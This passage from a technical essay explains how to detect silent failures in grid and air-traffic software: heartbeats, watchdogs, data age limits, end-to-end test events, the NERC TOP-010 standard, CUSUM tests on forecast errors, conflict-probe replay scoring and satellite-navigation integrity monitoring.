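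MISO's other tool monitored power flows on selected groups of lines. After Harding–Chamberlin failed at 15:05, this tool still counted the line as in service, so it did not predict that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload. NERC traced the error to the tool's data source, a shared outage database that was never meant for real-time use and that some companies updated only once a day. With accurate data, the tool would have shown the danger by 15:10, 22 minutes before Hanna–Juniper failed.

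MISO also received the signal that the switches on the Harding–Chamberlin line had opened, but its operators had to look up which line a switch belonged to. They found out that evening, when they reviewed the log, that the line had failed.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A stalled program can't send an error message, so a separate monitor checks for a heartbeat, a short message that the program sends at fixed intervals. The monitor restarts a timer each time a heartbeat arrives and alerts the operator if several in a row fail to arrive.

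A watchdog timer works on the same principle but usually acts without waiting for a person. It counts down, and the program must reset it before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the count runs out and the watchdog restarts the program. Watchdogs suit unattended equipment and faults that a restart will clear.

In Ohio, the move to the standby server carried the stalled program across intact, and the restart at 15:08 left it frozen. FirstEnergy and the supplier, GE, concluded that night that only a complete restart of the system would have cleared the fault. An automatic restart therefore also needs a test that the function has come back and a message telling the operator that it had been lost.

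The watchdog's countdown also has to be longer than the program's slowest legitimate cycle. During a storm, when many lines are failing, an alarm program may take many times longer than usual to work through its queue. If the countdown is set for a quiet day, the watchdog may restart the program during the storm, when operators most need it.

### How the interval sets the detection delay

Suppose a program sends a beat every T seconds, and the monitor sounds an alarm when the kth beat in a row fails to arrive. If the program dies u seconds after its last beat, the alarm comes kT − u seconds after the death. Since u can be anything from 0 to T, the delay lies between (k − 1)T and kT, and averages

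(k − ½)T.

Waiting for more missed beats before raising an alarm lengthens the delay, but it makes false alarms from lost messages less likely. If the network loses one beat in 1,000 at random, k beats in a row go missing about once in 1,000^k.

| Interval between beats | Missed beats before the alarm | Detection delay | Average delay | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 | 0–10 s | 5 s | 2.8 hours |
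| 10 s | 2 | 10–20 s | 15 s | 116 days |
| 10 s | 3 | 20–30 s | 25 s | 317 years |
| 30 s | 3 | 60–90 s | 75 s | 951 years |
| 2 s | 3 | 4–6 s | 5 s | 63 years |

Sending frequent beats and tolerating a few misses works much better than sending infrequent beats and tolerating none. Raising an alarm on the third missed two-second beat gives the same average delay as raising one on the first missed 10-second beat, but a false alarm every 63 years instead of every 2.8 hours. These figures assume that losses are independent. Real losses cluster, so false alarms are more frequent. For example, a 40-second network interruption loses about four 10-second beats in a row, and the monitor then reports a working program as dead. Operators would probably want to know about the interruption anyway, since it also blocks warnings from the program.

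How quickly a failure must be detected depends on how much time the controller has to act. With two minutes' warning of a head-on conflict, a controller has at most 63 seconds before one aircraft must start a 30-degree turn. Suppose Conflict Alert stops running just before it should have sounded. With heartbeats every 10 seconds and three allowed misses, the controller learns of the failure within 30 seconds and has at least 33 left, though the missed heartbeats don't identify the two aircraft. With heartbeats every 30 seconds, the controller learns of it after 60 to 90 seconds, which is almost always too late. Heartbeats help more when the program stops with no conflict near, which is more common and gives the controller time to start checking by eye.

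### What a heartbeat misses

A heartbeat shows only that the code that sends it is running. On the Cambrian Coast line, two software threads kept exchanging messages every half second after the thread that did the work had stopped. NERC describes the alarm program in Ohio as locked in an infinite loop. A program in that state can still show up as a running process, as it did in the startup checks at 15:08.

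A heartbeat is more useful when the part of the program that does the work sends it each time it finishes an item. The message can include the number of items completed and the age of the oldest one still waiting. FirstEnergy's alarm queue was growing from 14:14, so a limit on the age of the oldest item would have exposed the stall within minutes.

However, an alarm program with nothing to process completes no work, so it would look stalled. Designers can have it send a separate "nothing to do" message, but that message has to come from code that has actually checked the queue.

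A planner can send every progress beat on time and still give wrong answers. The Patriot battery at Dhahran would have sent beats throughout its 100 hours of operation, and its software would still have placed the range gate in the wrong part of the sky.

The monitor can also fail together with the program it watches. If FirstEnergy had run a monitor on the main server, it would have moved to the standby with everything else and failed there at 14:54. It is safer to have the operator's console count the heartbeats, because it can then raise the alarm without anything from the failed machine. If the console itself freezes, a moving element such as a running clock gives the operator a chance to notice, though the flat-lined charts in Ohio are a reason not to rely on this.

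### Age limits on data and results

A heartbeat checks that the program is running, and an age limit checks that its inputs and outputs are recent. Any value older than the limit changes colour on the screen or drops out of the calculation. In 2003, North American grid companies exchanged live readings every two to four seconds. For a reading that arrives every four seconds, a 12-second limit allows two missed updates in a row.

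Setting a maximum age for a planner's results works well for detecting that it has stopped. MISO's state estimator was supposed to run every five minutes, but its last good solution before a long gap was at 13:00. A label reading "last solved 13:00", with an alarm after two missed runs, would have warned staff at 13:10, 90 minutes before they noticed the problem.

Status reports are harder to check by age, because many systems send them only when something changes. If a line connected a week ago and has stayed connected, its status is old but still correct, whereas the status of Harding–Chamberlin in MISO's flow monitor became wrong as soon as the line failed. If companies update a database once a day, an age limit shorter than 24 hours will flag correct entries, and a longer one is useless for real-time work. The sender therefore has to repeat the status at short intervals even if nothing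 has changed, which turns the status report into a heartbeat.

An age limit also cannot detect a value that is recent but wrong. When the MISO operator wrongly said at 15:09 that the Stuart–Atlanta line was in service, the information was only seconds old. The error was detectable in the estimator, because its model did not match the measured flows.

### Test events through the whole chain

Each of these checks covers one link. A test event covers all of them at once, because it enters at the beginning of the chain and has to come out at the end. For a grid control room, the procedure could be as follows:

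1. Engineers add a fictitious switch to the incoming data.
2. Every five minutes, the data source reports that the switch has opened.
3. The report passes through data intake, the alarm program and the display in the same way as a real one.
4. The operator's console, which knows when to expect the alarm, checks that it arrived within a few seconds and raises a separate warning if it did not.
5. Once a shift, the operator acknowledges a test alarm by hand, which confirms that the sound and the screen reach a person.

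Such a test would have found the Ohio fault by 14:20. At 15:08, after the restart, the startup checks passed. NERC concluded that full testing of the critical functions at that point would have revealed that the alarm program was still not working, 34 minutes before the operators realised. NERC ordered FirstEnergy to write a procedure for such tests and for telling operators when a critical function fails.

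If test events run every five minutes, a failure can go undetected for up to five minutes plus the time allowed for the alarm to arrive. That is too slow for a conflict two minutes away, so a control room needs heartbeats to detect failures quickly as well as test events to catch failures that heartbeats miss.

A test event checks only the path it follows, so it won't reveal a fault on another path. At Guam, the low-altitude warning still worked in a distant ring but not on the approach to the runway, so a test with a simulated aircraft in that ring would have passed. Testers can catch more of these faults by varying the place and type of the event, and by choosing cases from the area where a miss would do the most harm.

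Test events can also contaminate live operations. A state estimator processes every reported switch as real, and two wrong line statuses were enough to disable MISO's estimator. Engineers can mark test events so that later stages ignore them, but then the events no longer test those stages. Unmarked events may end up in a real decision, as happened when Knight Capital's disaster-recovery data produced live price quotes.

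### Planted items in baggage screening

The last stage of the chain is a person, and airport security has long tested the people at that stage with planted items. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software shows a message that the item was a test. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see threats far more often than they would otherwise.

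Seeing more of them matters because people overlook rare targets, as Jeremy Wolfe's earlier experiment showed. Wolfe and colleagues then tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013). The screeners searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most one bag in 20 contained a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat and the screeners got feedback on every answer. The fifth was like the first three.

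Screeners detected more threats in the fourth and fifth blocks than in the first three. The benefit of a burst of frequent targets with feedback therefore seemed to last after targets became rare again. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice may explain some of the gain. Screeners also became more willing to call a bag suspicious, so part of the improvement came from a lower threshold rather than better perception.

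The parallel with a control room is imperfect, because a screener has to give an answer on every bag and an operator gets no such prompt. Planted items can also far outnumber real ones. If one bag in a million contains a real bomb and the software adds a fake to one in 50, there are 20,000 fakes for each real bomb. The message after each response tells the screener within seconds whether the bomb was fake. An operator who assumes that a frozen display is another exercise may lose minutes, so a control room that plants faults needs an equally quick way to tell operators which ones were planted.

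### The North American grid standard

The grid industry eventually turned some of these checks into binding rules. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010-1) applies to transmission operators, who run the high-voltage lines, and balancing authorities, who keep generation matched to demand. Its companion, IRO-018-1, covers reliability coordinators such as MISO. *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016), from the federal energy regulator FERC, approved both in September of that year. On NERC's timetable, they took effect in April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout.

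TOP-010-1 has four requirements:

- R1 obliges transmission operators to have a procedure for the quality of their real-time data. It must set criteria, show the data's quality to the operator, and include steps for getting bad data corrected when it affects their assessment of the grid.
- R2 obliges balancing authorities to do the same.
- R3 obliges transmission operators to have a similar procedure for the quality of their analysis, which includes state estimation and contingency analysis.
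- R4 obliges both to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) includes among the signs of bad data readings outside a set range, readings that have not changed within a set time, and values entered by hand. For analysis, the criteria may include whether the calculation converged and how far its results differ from live measurements. For R4, the document gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples and says that a stall of the alarm processor must not cause the monitor to fail.

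That last condition closely matches the Ohio fault, but it is weaker than full independence. An earlier draft of R4 required an independent monitor. The drafters removed the word "independent" for clarity, and the monitor may now be an application inside the system it watches, as long as the two do not fail together. This is cheaper and covers a stalled alarm program, but the designer has the harder job of showing that no single server failure, overload or restart can stop both the monitor and the system.

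The standard also lets each company choose how old a reading may be. R4 does not specify how soon the notification must come, so its wording would allow a monitor that takes half an hour to send it. The standard does not require test events, and a company can offer system specifications as evidence that it has a monitor. The rationale's example of an age check covers only analogue readings such as voltages, whereas the bad data in MISO's flow monitor was the status of a line.

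NERC had rated the data-quality requirements as medium risk, which by its definition means that a violation is unlikely to lead to instability or cascading failures. FERC disagreed, citing the 2003 blackout, in which poor diagnostic support had been one of four groups of causes. It also argued that the data used for monitoring the grid should not be rated lower than the duty to monitor it, which existing rules already rated high. FERC ordered NERC to raise R1 and R2 to high, and NERC filed the change that November.

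The order did not change R4, which NERC still rates medium in the current text. This seems inconsistent with NERC's own investigation, which found that the missing alarm-failure detection was a necessary cause of the largest blackout in North American history. In Ohio, lines failed within the hour and nobody was watching by other means, which weakens the likely defence that a dead alarm program does no harm unless both happen.

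The version in force is TOP-010-1(i). *Reliability Standards*, a list published by the energy regulator in New Brunswick, Canada (NBEUB), has entries up to August 2026 and shows no successor. For the United States, *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for the Texas regional body, listed the standards due to take effect over the following three years and included no new version of TOP-010.

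## Comparing predictions with what happens

A planner can pass heartbeat, age-limit and test-alarm checks while its forecasts are wrong. To detect this, a monitor has to compare the forecasts with what happened. A similar check worked on the day of the 2003 blackout, when the regional coordinator's state estimator flagged its own bad solution.

The difference between a prediction and the observation is the residual. Engineers can learn little from a single residual, because every forecast has some error. They first need to measure how large residuals normally are, using a period when they have good reason to believe the planner was working. The average residual over that period should be close to zero, and the standard deviation measures the spread. If residuals follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 99.7% lie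 within three.

Comparing predictions with outcomes suits planners whose output is a number. In *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, a thesis based on a NASA simulation, Hunt (2013) points out that arrival-time predictions depend on wind forecasts and on assumptions about aircraft performance. They tend to become less accurate by degrees and are rarely simply right or wrong. Hunt argues that controllers therefore have to readjust how far they rely on such a tool at the start of every shift. Recent residuals, the differences between predicted and actual arrival times, would give them a figure on which to base that adjustment.

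### A planner that is 30 seconds out

Suppose a planner predicts, 20 minutes ahead, when each airliner will pass a fixed point on its way to an airport. One aircraft passes the point every two minutes. When the planner is working, its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 30 seconds. Then its wind feed freezes, and the real headwind becomes 11 knots stronger than the planner assumes, so aircraft arrive an average of 30 seconds later than predicted. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 3.75 nautical miles in 30 seconds, which is three-quarters of the minimum separation at high altitude.

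The simplest test raises an alarm when any aircraft is more than 90 seconds (three standard deviations) early or late. If a bias makes aircraft 30 seconds late on average, an aircraft sets off the alarm only when it is more than a minute later than that average, which happens about once in 44 arrivals.

The cumulative-sum test, often shortened to CUSUM, adds up small errors that all point the same way:

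1. Take the number of seconds by which an aircraft is late, counting early arrivals as negative.
2. Subtract an allowance of half a standard deviation, here 15 seconds.
3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit of five standard deviations, here 150 seconds.

A second running total does the same for early arrivals. Ten invented arrivals with the wind feed frozen show how the total builds up:

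| Arrival | Seconds late | Added after the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| 3 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | −5 | −20 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 7 | 40 | 25 | 110 |
| 8 | 20 | 5 | 115 |
| 9 | 5 | −10 | 105 |
| 10 | 65 | 50 | 155 (alarm) |

No aircraft was 90 seconds late, so the simple rule would not have raised an alarm. When the planner is healthy, each arrival lowers the total by an average of 15 seconds, so the total keeps returning to zero. With a 30-second bias, each arrival raises the total by an average of 15 seconds, so it reaches 150 seconds after about ten arrivals.

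The alarm also gives the operator an estimate of the bias. The estimate is the total divided by the number of arrivals since the total was last zero, plus the allowance. Here that is 155/10 + 15 = 30.5 seconds.

### How long detection takes

The run length is the average number of observations before an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives it for both tests with this allowance and limit. The times below assume one arrival every two minutes.

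| Bias | Cumulative sum | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 465 arrivals, 15.5 hours | 370 arrivals, 12.3 hours |
| 15 seconds | 38 arrivals, 76 minutes | 155 arrivals, 5.2 hours |
| 30 seconds | 10.4 arrivals, 21 minutes | 43.9 arrivals, 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 4.0 arrivals, 8 minutes | 6.3 arrivals, 13 minutes |
| 90 seconds | 2.6 arrivals, 5 minutes | 2.0 arrivals, 4 minutes |

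The cumulative sum finds a 30-second bias four times as fast as the simple rule and raises fewer false alarms. The simple rule is slightly faster for very large errors, and the chapter notes that engineers often run both for this reason. Together they would raise a false alarm about every seven hours at worst.

These times depend on traffic. At five arrivals an hour, as there might be at night, ten arrivals take two hours. Detection times also vary widely. With the limit lowered to 3.5 standard deviations, detection takes about seven arrivals on average, but roughly one run in 40 takes more than 18.

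Engineers choose the allowance to suit the bias they most want to find. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, sets it at half the size of that bias. With this allowance, no other test with the same false alarm rate detects that bias faster, as George Moustakides proved in 1986. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) adds that the cumulative sum's published run length is also its worst case, because the calculation starts the total at zero and the alarm comes sooner if the total is higher when the fault begins. The critique found that a more elaborate chart, which some statisticians had proposed as an improvement, did no better on this measure and often did worse.

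A planner that has just restarted deserves more suspicion than one that has run well for a week. James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested in 1982 starting the total at half the limit (75 seconds here) after a restart. If the bias remains after the restart, this cuts the average detection time from 21 minutes to 13. According to the textbook chapter, it also makes false alarms more frequent, with one every 430 arrivals instead of every 465.

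Even 13 minutes is too long to help two aircraft that are two minutes from losing separation. The test is useful against faults that make every forecast slightly wrong, such as a frozen wind feed, because it can expose them before the planner has to rely on one of those forecasts in a conflict.

### A wrong spread and a shared wind

The run lengths hold only if engineers know the true spread. If the real standard deviation is 40 seconds and they have set the limits for 30, the simple rule's 90-second limit is only 2.25 standard deviations. The rule then raises a false alarm about once in 41 arrivals, or every 82 minutes instead of every 12 hours. Spread also grows with look-ahead time, so a planner that forecasts both five and 20 minutes ahead needs a separate standard deviation for each.

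Arrival errors are probably skewed towards lateness too, because an aircraft can lose far more time than it can make up. When errors are strongly skewed, engineers have to raise the cumulative-sum limit by about 40 per cent to keep false alarms as rare as they would be with normally distributed errors.

Shared errors are a bigger problem. Aircraft that arrive within the same half-hour have flown through much the same air, so if the wind forecast is wrong, they tend to be late together. Suppose that the errors of any two aircraft in a group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard deviation of the group's average error is then 22 seconds, compared with 9.5 seconds if the errors were independent. As a result, a healthy planner would produce ten arrivals averaging at least 30 seconds late about once in 11 groups, rather than about once in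 1,300.

A running total adds neighbouring errors together, so positive correlation between them makes it reach the limit more often by chance. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* analysed a close relative of the cumulative sum and found that false alarms become more frequent as positive correlation between successive observations gets stronger.

*Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* (Wieringa, 1998) examines the three-standard-deviation rule on data in which each error includes a fixed fraction (the carry-over) of the previous one. If the carry-over is 0.9, the total spread of the errors is 2.3 times the spread of their new part, so limits based on the new part alone would be far too narrow. Limits based on the total spread cause fewer false alarms than with independent data, but they slow detection. When Wieringa tightened them to match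 the false alarm rate for independent data, the rule detected a bias almost as quickly as it does for such data at carry-overs of up to 0.6, but considerably more slowly at 0.9. Engineers can instead model the carry-over and test only the part of each error that the model doesn't explain. For positively correlated data, this did worse than adjusting the limits, but Wieringa's modified version did better than both.

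An engineer looking for broken software may consider an alarm caused by a wind error false, but a controller would want to know that every arrival time on the screen is half a minute out, whatever the reason. Separate running totals for different directions of flight can help tell the causes apart. If a westerly wind is stronger than forecast, westbound aircraft arrive late and eastbound aircraft early, whereas a slow planner clock makes both groups appear late.

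### Evidence before the 20 minutes are up

Nobody can check a 20-minute forecast until 20 minutes have passed. When the wind feed froze in the example, one aircraft was 20 minutes from the point, and it is the first to be a full 30 seconds late. Aircraft ahead of it are late by less, so on average the alarm comes between 21 and 41 minutes after the freeze.

Most planners repeatedly forecast when the same event will happen, and a monitor can compare these forecasts with one another. If each forecast makes good use of everything known at the time, revisions to earlier and later times should average zero. If the forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the monitor has evidence of a fault before the event happens.

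Suppose the planner recalculates each arrival time every five minutes. It accounts for the aircraft's delay so far but still uses the outdated wind for the rest of the flight, so each new forecast is about 7.5 seconds later than the last. If the normal 30-second spread builds up in four independent steps over the 20 minutes, each step has a standard deviation of 15 seconds. A cumulative-sum test can be tuned to this smaller bias with an allowance of a quarter of a standard deviation and a limit of about 11. By a standard approximation, it then raises a false alarm once in 15.5 hours, the same rate as the test on arrivals.

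| | Scoring arrivals | Scoring revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in each observation | 30 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Normal standard deviation | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Observations per minute | 0.5 | 2 |
| Observations needed, on average | 10 | 41 |
| Time to collect them | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Time before every observation has the full bias | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Latest average time of alarm | 41 minutes | 26 minutes |

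Both tests take the same time to collect enough evidence, because four small revisions contain as much information about the bias as one arrival. The only difference in timing is that the revision test starts 15 minutes sooner.

Comparing successive forecasts can't detect a constant error. If someone has entered the wrong position for the fixed point, every forecast for an aircraft may be wrong by the same 30 seconds, and the error will show only when the aircraft arrives. Forecasts that never change are also suspicious. A healthy planner in this example revises its forecast twice a minute, usually by several seconds, so five minutes without any change would mean that it was repeating old results.

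Conflict predictions move around too. Paglione, Oaks and Ryan, in *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe*, follow a pair of flights through a test at the FAA's technical centre, using a scenario built from recorded traffic. The aircraft lost separation at 14:27:10. Before that, a prototype probe had posted four alerts:

| Posted | Withdrawn | Predicted start of conflict | Earlier than the real start by |
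|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10:25 | 14:10:29 | 14:24:35 | 2 min 35 s |
| 14:11:58 | 14:14:29 | 14:26:21 | 49 s |
| 14:20:57 | 14:21:00 | 14:25:24 | 1 min 46 s |
| 14:25:05 | Still active at the conflict | 14:26:23 | 47 s |

The predicted start moved later, then earlier, then later again, which is consistent with ordinary uncertainty. All four predictions were early, but a monitor would need data from many pairs of aircraft, not just one, to tell whether the probe is biased. Two of the alerts lasted no more than four seconds. The number of such short alerts is another measure that doesn't depend on outcomes, and a sudden rise in it would be worth investigating.

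The example also shows why a monitor needs data on clearances, the instructions controllers give to pilots. The third alert disappeared because a controller had told one aircraft to hold its altitude, and the fourth appeared in the same second as a clearance to descend. In both cases the plan for the flight had changed, so the revised prediction was not evidence against the probe.

### Conflicts that controllers prevent

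Outcomes are a misleading check on a prediction when people act on it. If a probe predicts that two aircraft will lose separation and the controller turns one of them, the conflict never happens. A monitor that only compared alerts with events would count this correct and useful alert as false.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that a probe raises 100 alerts, that 50 are correct and that controllers prevent 49 of those conflicts. The record then shows one correct alert in 100. If a fault halves the probe's accuracy, so that only 25 alerts are correct, the record will show one correct alert or none, and nobody could detect the fault from the outcomes. Misses are hidden in the same way, because controllers usually resolve conflicts that the probe fails to predict.

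In *Conflict Detection Performance Analysis for Function Allocation Using Time-Shifted Recorded Traffic Data*, a NASA study, Guerreiro, Butler and colleagues note that when conflicts are prevented, it is unclear what counts as a missed detection. They define a true conflict as one that exists between the aircraft's real paths "in the absence of a resolution maneuver". In live traffic, however, nobody can observe the path an aircraft would have flown if the controller had left it alone.

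A live monitor can avoid the problem by scoring predicted positions instead of predicted conflicts. It compares each aircraft's predicted and actual positions until the next clearance and discards the rest of the forecast, so a controller's intervention shortens the record without corrupting it. The remaining data still underrepresent crowded airspace, where controllers intervene most. A planner that is least accurate there will look more accurate than it is, especially on its longest forecasts.

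### Replaying recorded traffic

To score conflict predictions themselves, FAA engineers use the time-shifted replays that produced Conflict Probe's hit and false alarm rates. The recordings contain a few hours of radar tracks, flight plans, clearances and weather. The time shifts create conflicts that nobody resolves, because the aircraft only repeat their recorded movements. Engineers can therefore compare the probe's alerts with the conflicts that occur in the replay.

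Paglione and colleagues use scenarios of 1,500 to 3,000 flights with more than 100 conflicts, and score them as follows:

1. For each conflict, they look for an alert that appeared before the conflict began and was still active when it did.
2. The alert counts as valid if it gave enough warning. The minimum is between one and five minutes, depending on the type of probe. A later alert counts as a miss, unless the probe had no chance to be earlier, for example because a clearance had just changed an aircraft's path.
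3. Any alert left over is potentially false. They discard it if the probe withdrew it because of a clearance, or if there is no radar data for the time of the predicted conflict.

The test of the method used two hours of traffic recorded at the Indianapolis en route centre in May 1999, which gave 211 conflicts and 1,715 encounters in which aircraft came near each other without a conflict. One run of the scenario used the ordinary wind forecast, and the other used the forecast with a 60-knot error added.

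| | Ordinary forecast | 60-knot wind error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conflicts | 37 | 43 |
| False alerts | 449 | 522 |

Because both runs used the same traffic, Paglione and colleagues compared only the cases in which the results differed. False alerts and misses both rose by 16 per cent, but only the rise in false alerts was statistically significant. For misses, the results differed in only 18 conflicts, of which 12 were caught only with the ordinary forecast and six only with the faulty one. That is too few to detect a rise of this size reliably, so the result doesn't show that a wind error leaves misses unaffected.

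The experiment also shows that alert counts are not very sensitive to faults. A 60-knot error along an aircraft's path puts the aircraft 20 miles from its predicted position after 20 minutes. Comparing predicted and actual positions would reveal that error after a few aircraft, whereas the number of alerts over two hours changed by only a sixth.

The score also depends on which conflicts the scenario contains. Two aircraft cruising straight at each other are easy for a probe to detect. It is harder to detect a conflict between a climbing aircraft and a descending one that are flying in nearly the same direction and only just break the separation rule. Oaks (2003) argues that recorded field data are essential for a fair test, and compares three ways of shifting flights. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, recorded tracks include real turns and stepped climbs that are hard to simulate, but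 they also include radar errors and gaps that engineers must clean up. A flight shifted by an hour also keeps the speeds it flew in the original wind, so long shifts may introduce errors that the probe did not cause.

Even with a perfect replay, a strict score counts each prediction as either right or wrong. Two aircraft that pass just over five miles apart count as no conflict, although many controllers would have watched them closely. The engineering study of Washington traffic that Rein and colleagues drew on therefore also used a graded score, which counts such a pair as partly a conflict. With the best settings, 20 per cent of alerts were correct under the strict score and 35 per cent under the graded one.

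Replay tests a version of the software on past traffic, so it can catch a faulty upgrade before controllers depend on it, but it can't show that the live system's wind feed froze ten minutes ago. A centre could replay each day's recording overnight with that day's settings. This might have exposed a change like the one at Guam within a day, if the replay included aircraft in the area where someone had switched the warning off.

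### Checking that aircraft follow the assumed path

A forecast can also fail because the aircraft leaves its planned route. Conflict Probe assumes that each flight will follow its cleared route, so a flight that strays produces alerts about places it will never reach. In a replay of about 11,000 encounters from the Chicago centre, engineers tested a set of rules for identifying and excluding flights that had left their routes. Rein and colleagues report that the share of alerts that were correct rose from 12 to about 25 per cent, and the share of harmless encounters that set off an alert fell from about 13 to 5 per cent. This suggests that off-route flights caused many of the apparent false alarms.

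Conformance monitoring checks whether aircraft follow their clearances, which is one of the planner's main assumptions. Controllers have always done this by eye, for safety and security. Reynolds and Hansman's *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches* applies the methods engineers use to detect faults in machines. A model predicts what an aircraft that obeys its clearance would do, and the residual is the difference between that prediction and what radar shows. Aircraft never fly exactly as a model predicts, so it is difficult to choose a threshold that separates real deviations from the model's inaccuracy.

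Detection is faster if the monitor uses more than position. An aircraft flying at 450 knots on a heading five degrees off its route drifts sideways by about 0.65 miles a minute, so an alarm set at one mile sounds after about 92 seconds. The heading is wrong from the start, so a monitor that receives it from the aircraft could raise an alarm within one or two updates. Hansman and Reynolds (2003) tested this idea on a sideways deviation, using a very simple model. Their preliminary results suggest that adding quantities that describe how the position is changing, such as heading, speeds up detection.

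Mann, in *Aircraft taxiway conformance monitoring*, simulated aircraft taxiing at Cleveland's airport. To check timing, the software compares the aircraft's position with an imaginary point moving at the assigned speed, and raises an alarm when the two are too far apart. It detected non-conforming aircraft within two position measurements, with few false alarms in several kinds of deviation. That delay would be up to two seconds with measurements every second, or 24 seconds with a radar that updates every 12. Taxiing is an easy case because the pavement limits where an aircraft can go, and simulated aircraft behave more predictably than real ones.

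The number of aircraft that deviate helps to locate the fault. If one aircraft leaves its assumed path, the likely cause is its pilot, or a clearance that nobody entered into the computer. Suppose each aircraft in a sector of 20 has a 1 per cent chance of being off its route at any moment. If they deviate independently, three or more will be off route together about 0.1 per cent of the time. If three deviate at once, the controller should therefore suspect the planner's copy of the routes before the pilots. Thunderstorms are the main exception, because pilots steer around the same cloud. Even then, the planner's forecasts for those aircraft are wrong until someone enters the new routes.

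## Independent checks and common failures

A monitor that compares forecasts with events has to wait for the events, and one that compares successive forecasts can't find an error they all share. A second source of the same information can reveal both kinds of fault at once, as long as whatever caused the planner's error hasn't affected that source too. Satellite navigation has the most thoroughly engineered check of this kind. Pilots use satellite positions to fly approaches through cloud, and a position that is wrong by a mile looks as precise on the display as a correct one.

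### Four satellites, five and six

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. It needs at least four satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. With only four, the measurements fit one position exactly even if one satellite is transmitting the wrong time. The receiver then shows a wrong position and has no extra measurement to reveal the fault.

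A fifth satellite supplies that measurement. The receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and calculate five positions from five groups of four. The positions agree to within the normal measurement error if all the satellites are healthy, and scatter if one is faulty. This detects the fault but can't identify the faulty satellite, because each group of four fits its own position exactly. With six satellites, each group of five has one more satellite than it needs to calculate a position, so the receiver can check whether the group is consistent. Only the group without the faulty satellite is, so the receiver can exclude that satellite and keep working. A barometric altimeter can replace one satellite in either test. Engineers call this method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

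The test is weaker when the satellites are bunched in one part of the sky. A receiver that smooths its position over time may also follow a satellite that drifts slowly, because no single step is large enough to stand out. The standard test also assumes that only one satellite is faulty. Adding satellites makes a single fault easier to find, but it also makes two simultaneous faults more likely. If each satellite has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty at any moment, the chance of two faults together is about 3 in a billion with eight satellites in view (28 pairs) and about 15 times higher with 30 in view (435 pairs).

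### Putting a number on silent failure

Aviation authorities specify how good a satellite position must be with four quantities:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate without a warning.
- The protection level is the receiver's running estimate of how large its error could be. The receiver sets it high enough that the true error should almost never exceed it.
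- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the position going out of tolerance and the warning reaching the user.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the position goes out of tolerance and no warning arrives within that time.

The integrity risk is the permitted rate of silent failure. For services that broadcast precise corrections, Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* counts a position as out of tolerance once its error exceeds the protection level, even if the error is still within the alert limit.

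The receiver can't measure its own error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If its vertical errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four metres, about one error in 10 million exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, or 21 metres. This protection level is below the alert limit of 35 metres, so the pilot may continue. If the standard deviation grows to seven metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres and the receiver withdraws vertical guidance, although its actual error at that moment may be only a metre.

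ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the limits for each phase of flight. The European GNSS Service Centre lists them in its definition of the service that EGNOS, Europe's system for correcting and checking GPS, provides to aircraft. Two of the phases are far apart:

| | En route over oceans and quiet continental areas | Category I precision approach |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 7.4 km | 40 m |
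| Vertical alert limit | None | 10 to 35 m |
| Time to alert | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 1 in 10 million per hour | 2 in 10 million per approach |

These figures come from the November 2023 edition. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) updated the compliance information to reflect a later ICAO amendment, so a designer should check the figures against ICAO's current text.

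An aircraft cruising at 450 knots covers 37.5 nautical miles in five minutes, which is acceptable over an ocean where the nearest traffic is far away. On a Category I approach, the pilot may descend to about 200 feet before seeing the runway. At 140 knots on a normal three-degree slope, the aircraft loses about 75 of those feet in six seconds.

EGNOS checks GPS satellites from the ground. Its 37 monitoring stations each send their measurements to a control centre every second. Because the stations' positions are precisely known, any disagreement comes from the measurements. The control centre estimates the remaining error for each satellite and broadcasts corrections and warnings through satellites in geostationary orbit.

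EGNOS meets ICAO's integrity requirement but not its continuity requirement, which limits unexpected losses of service. For approaches with vertical guidance, ICAO allows a loss of service in about one in 125,000 periods of 15 seconds. EGNOS commits to about one in 10,000 in the core of Europe, and to more frequent losses elsewhere. ICAO lets national authorities publish approaches anyway if they take precautions against an interruption. The same tradeoff could be reasonable for a planner used in time-critical control, since an operator can prepare for a planner that sometimes stops giving advice but not for one that gives wrong advice without warning.

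### Disturbances that reach every satellite

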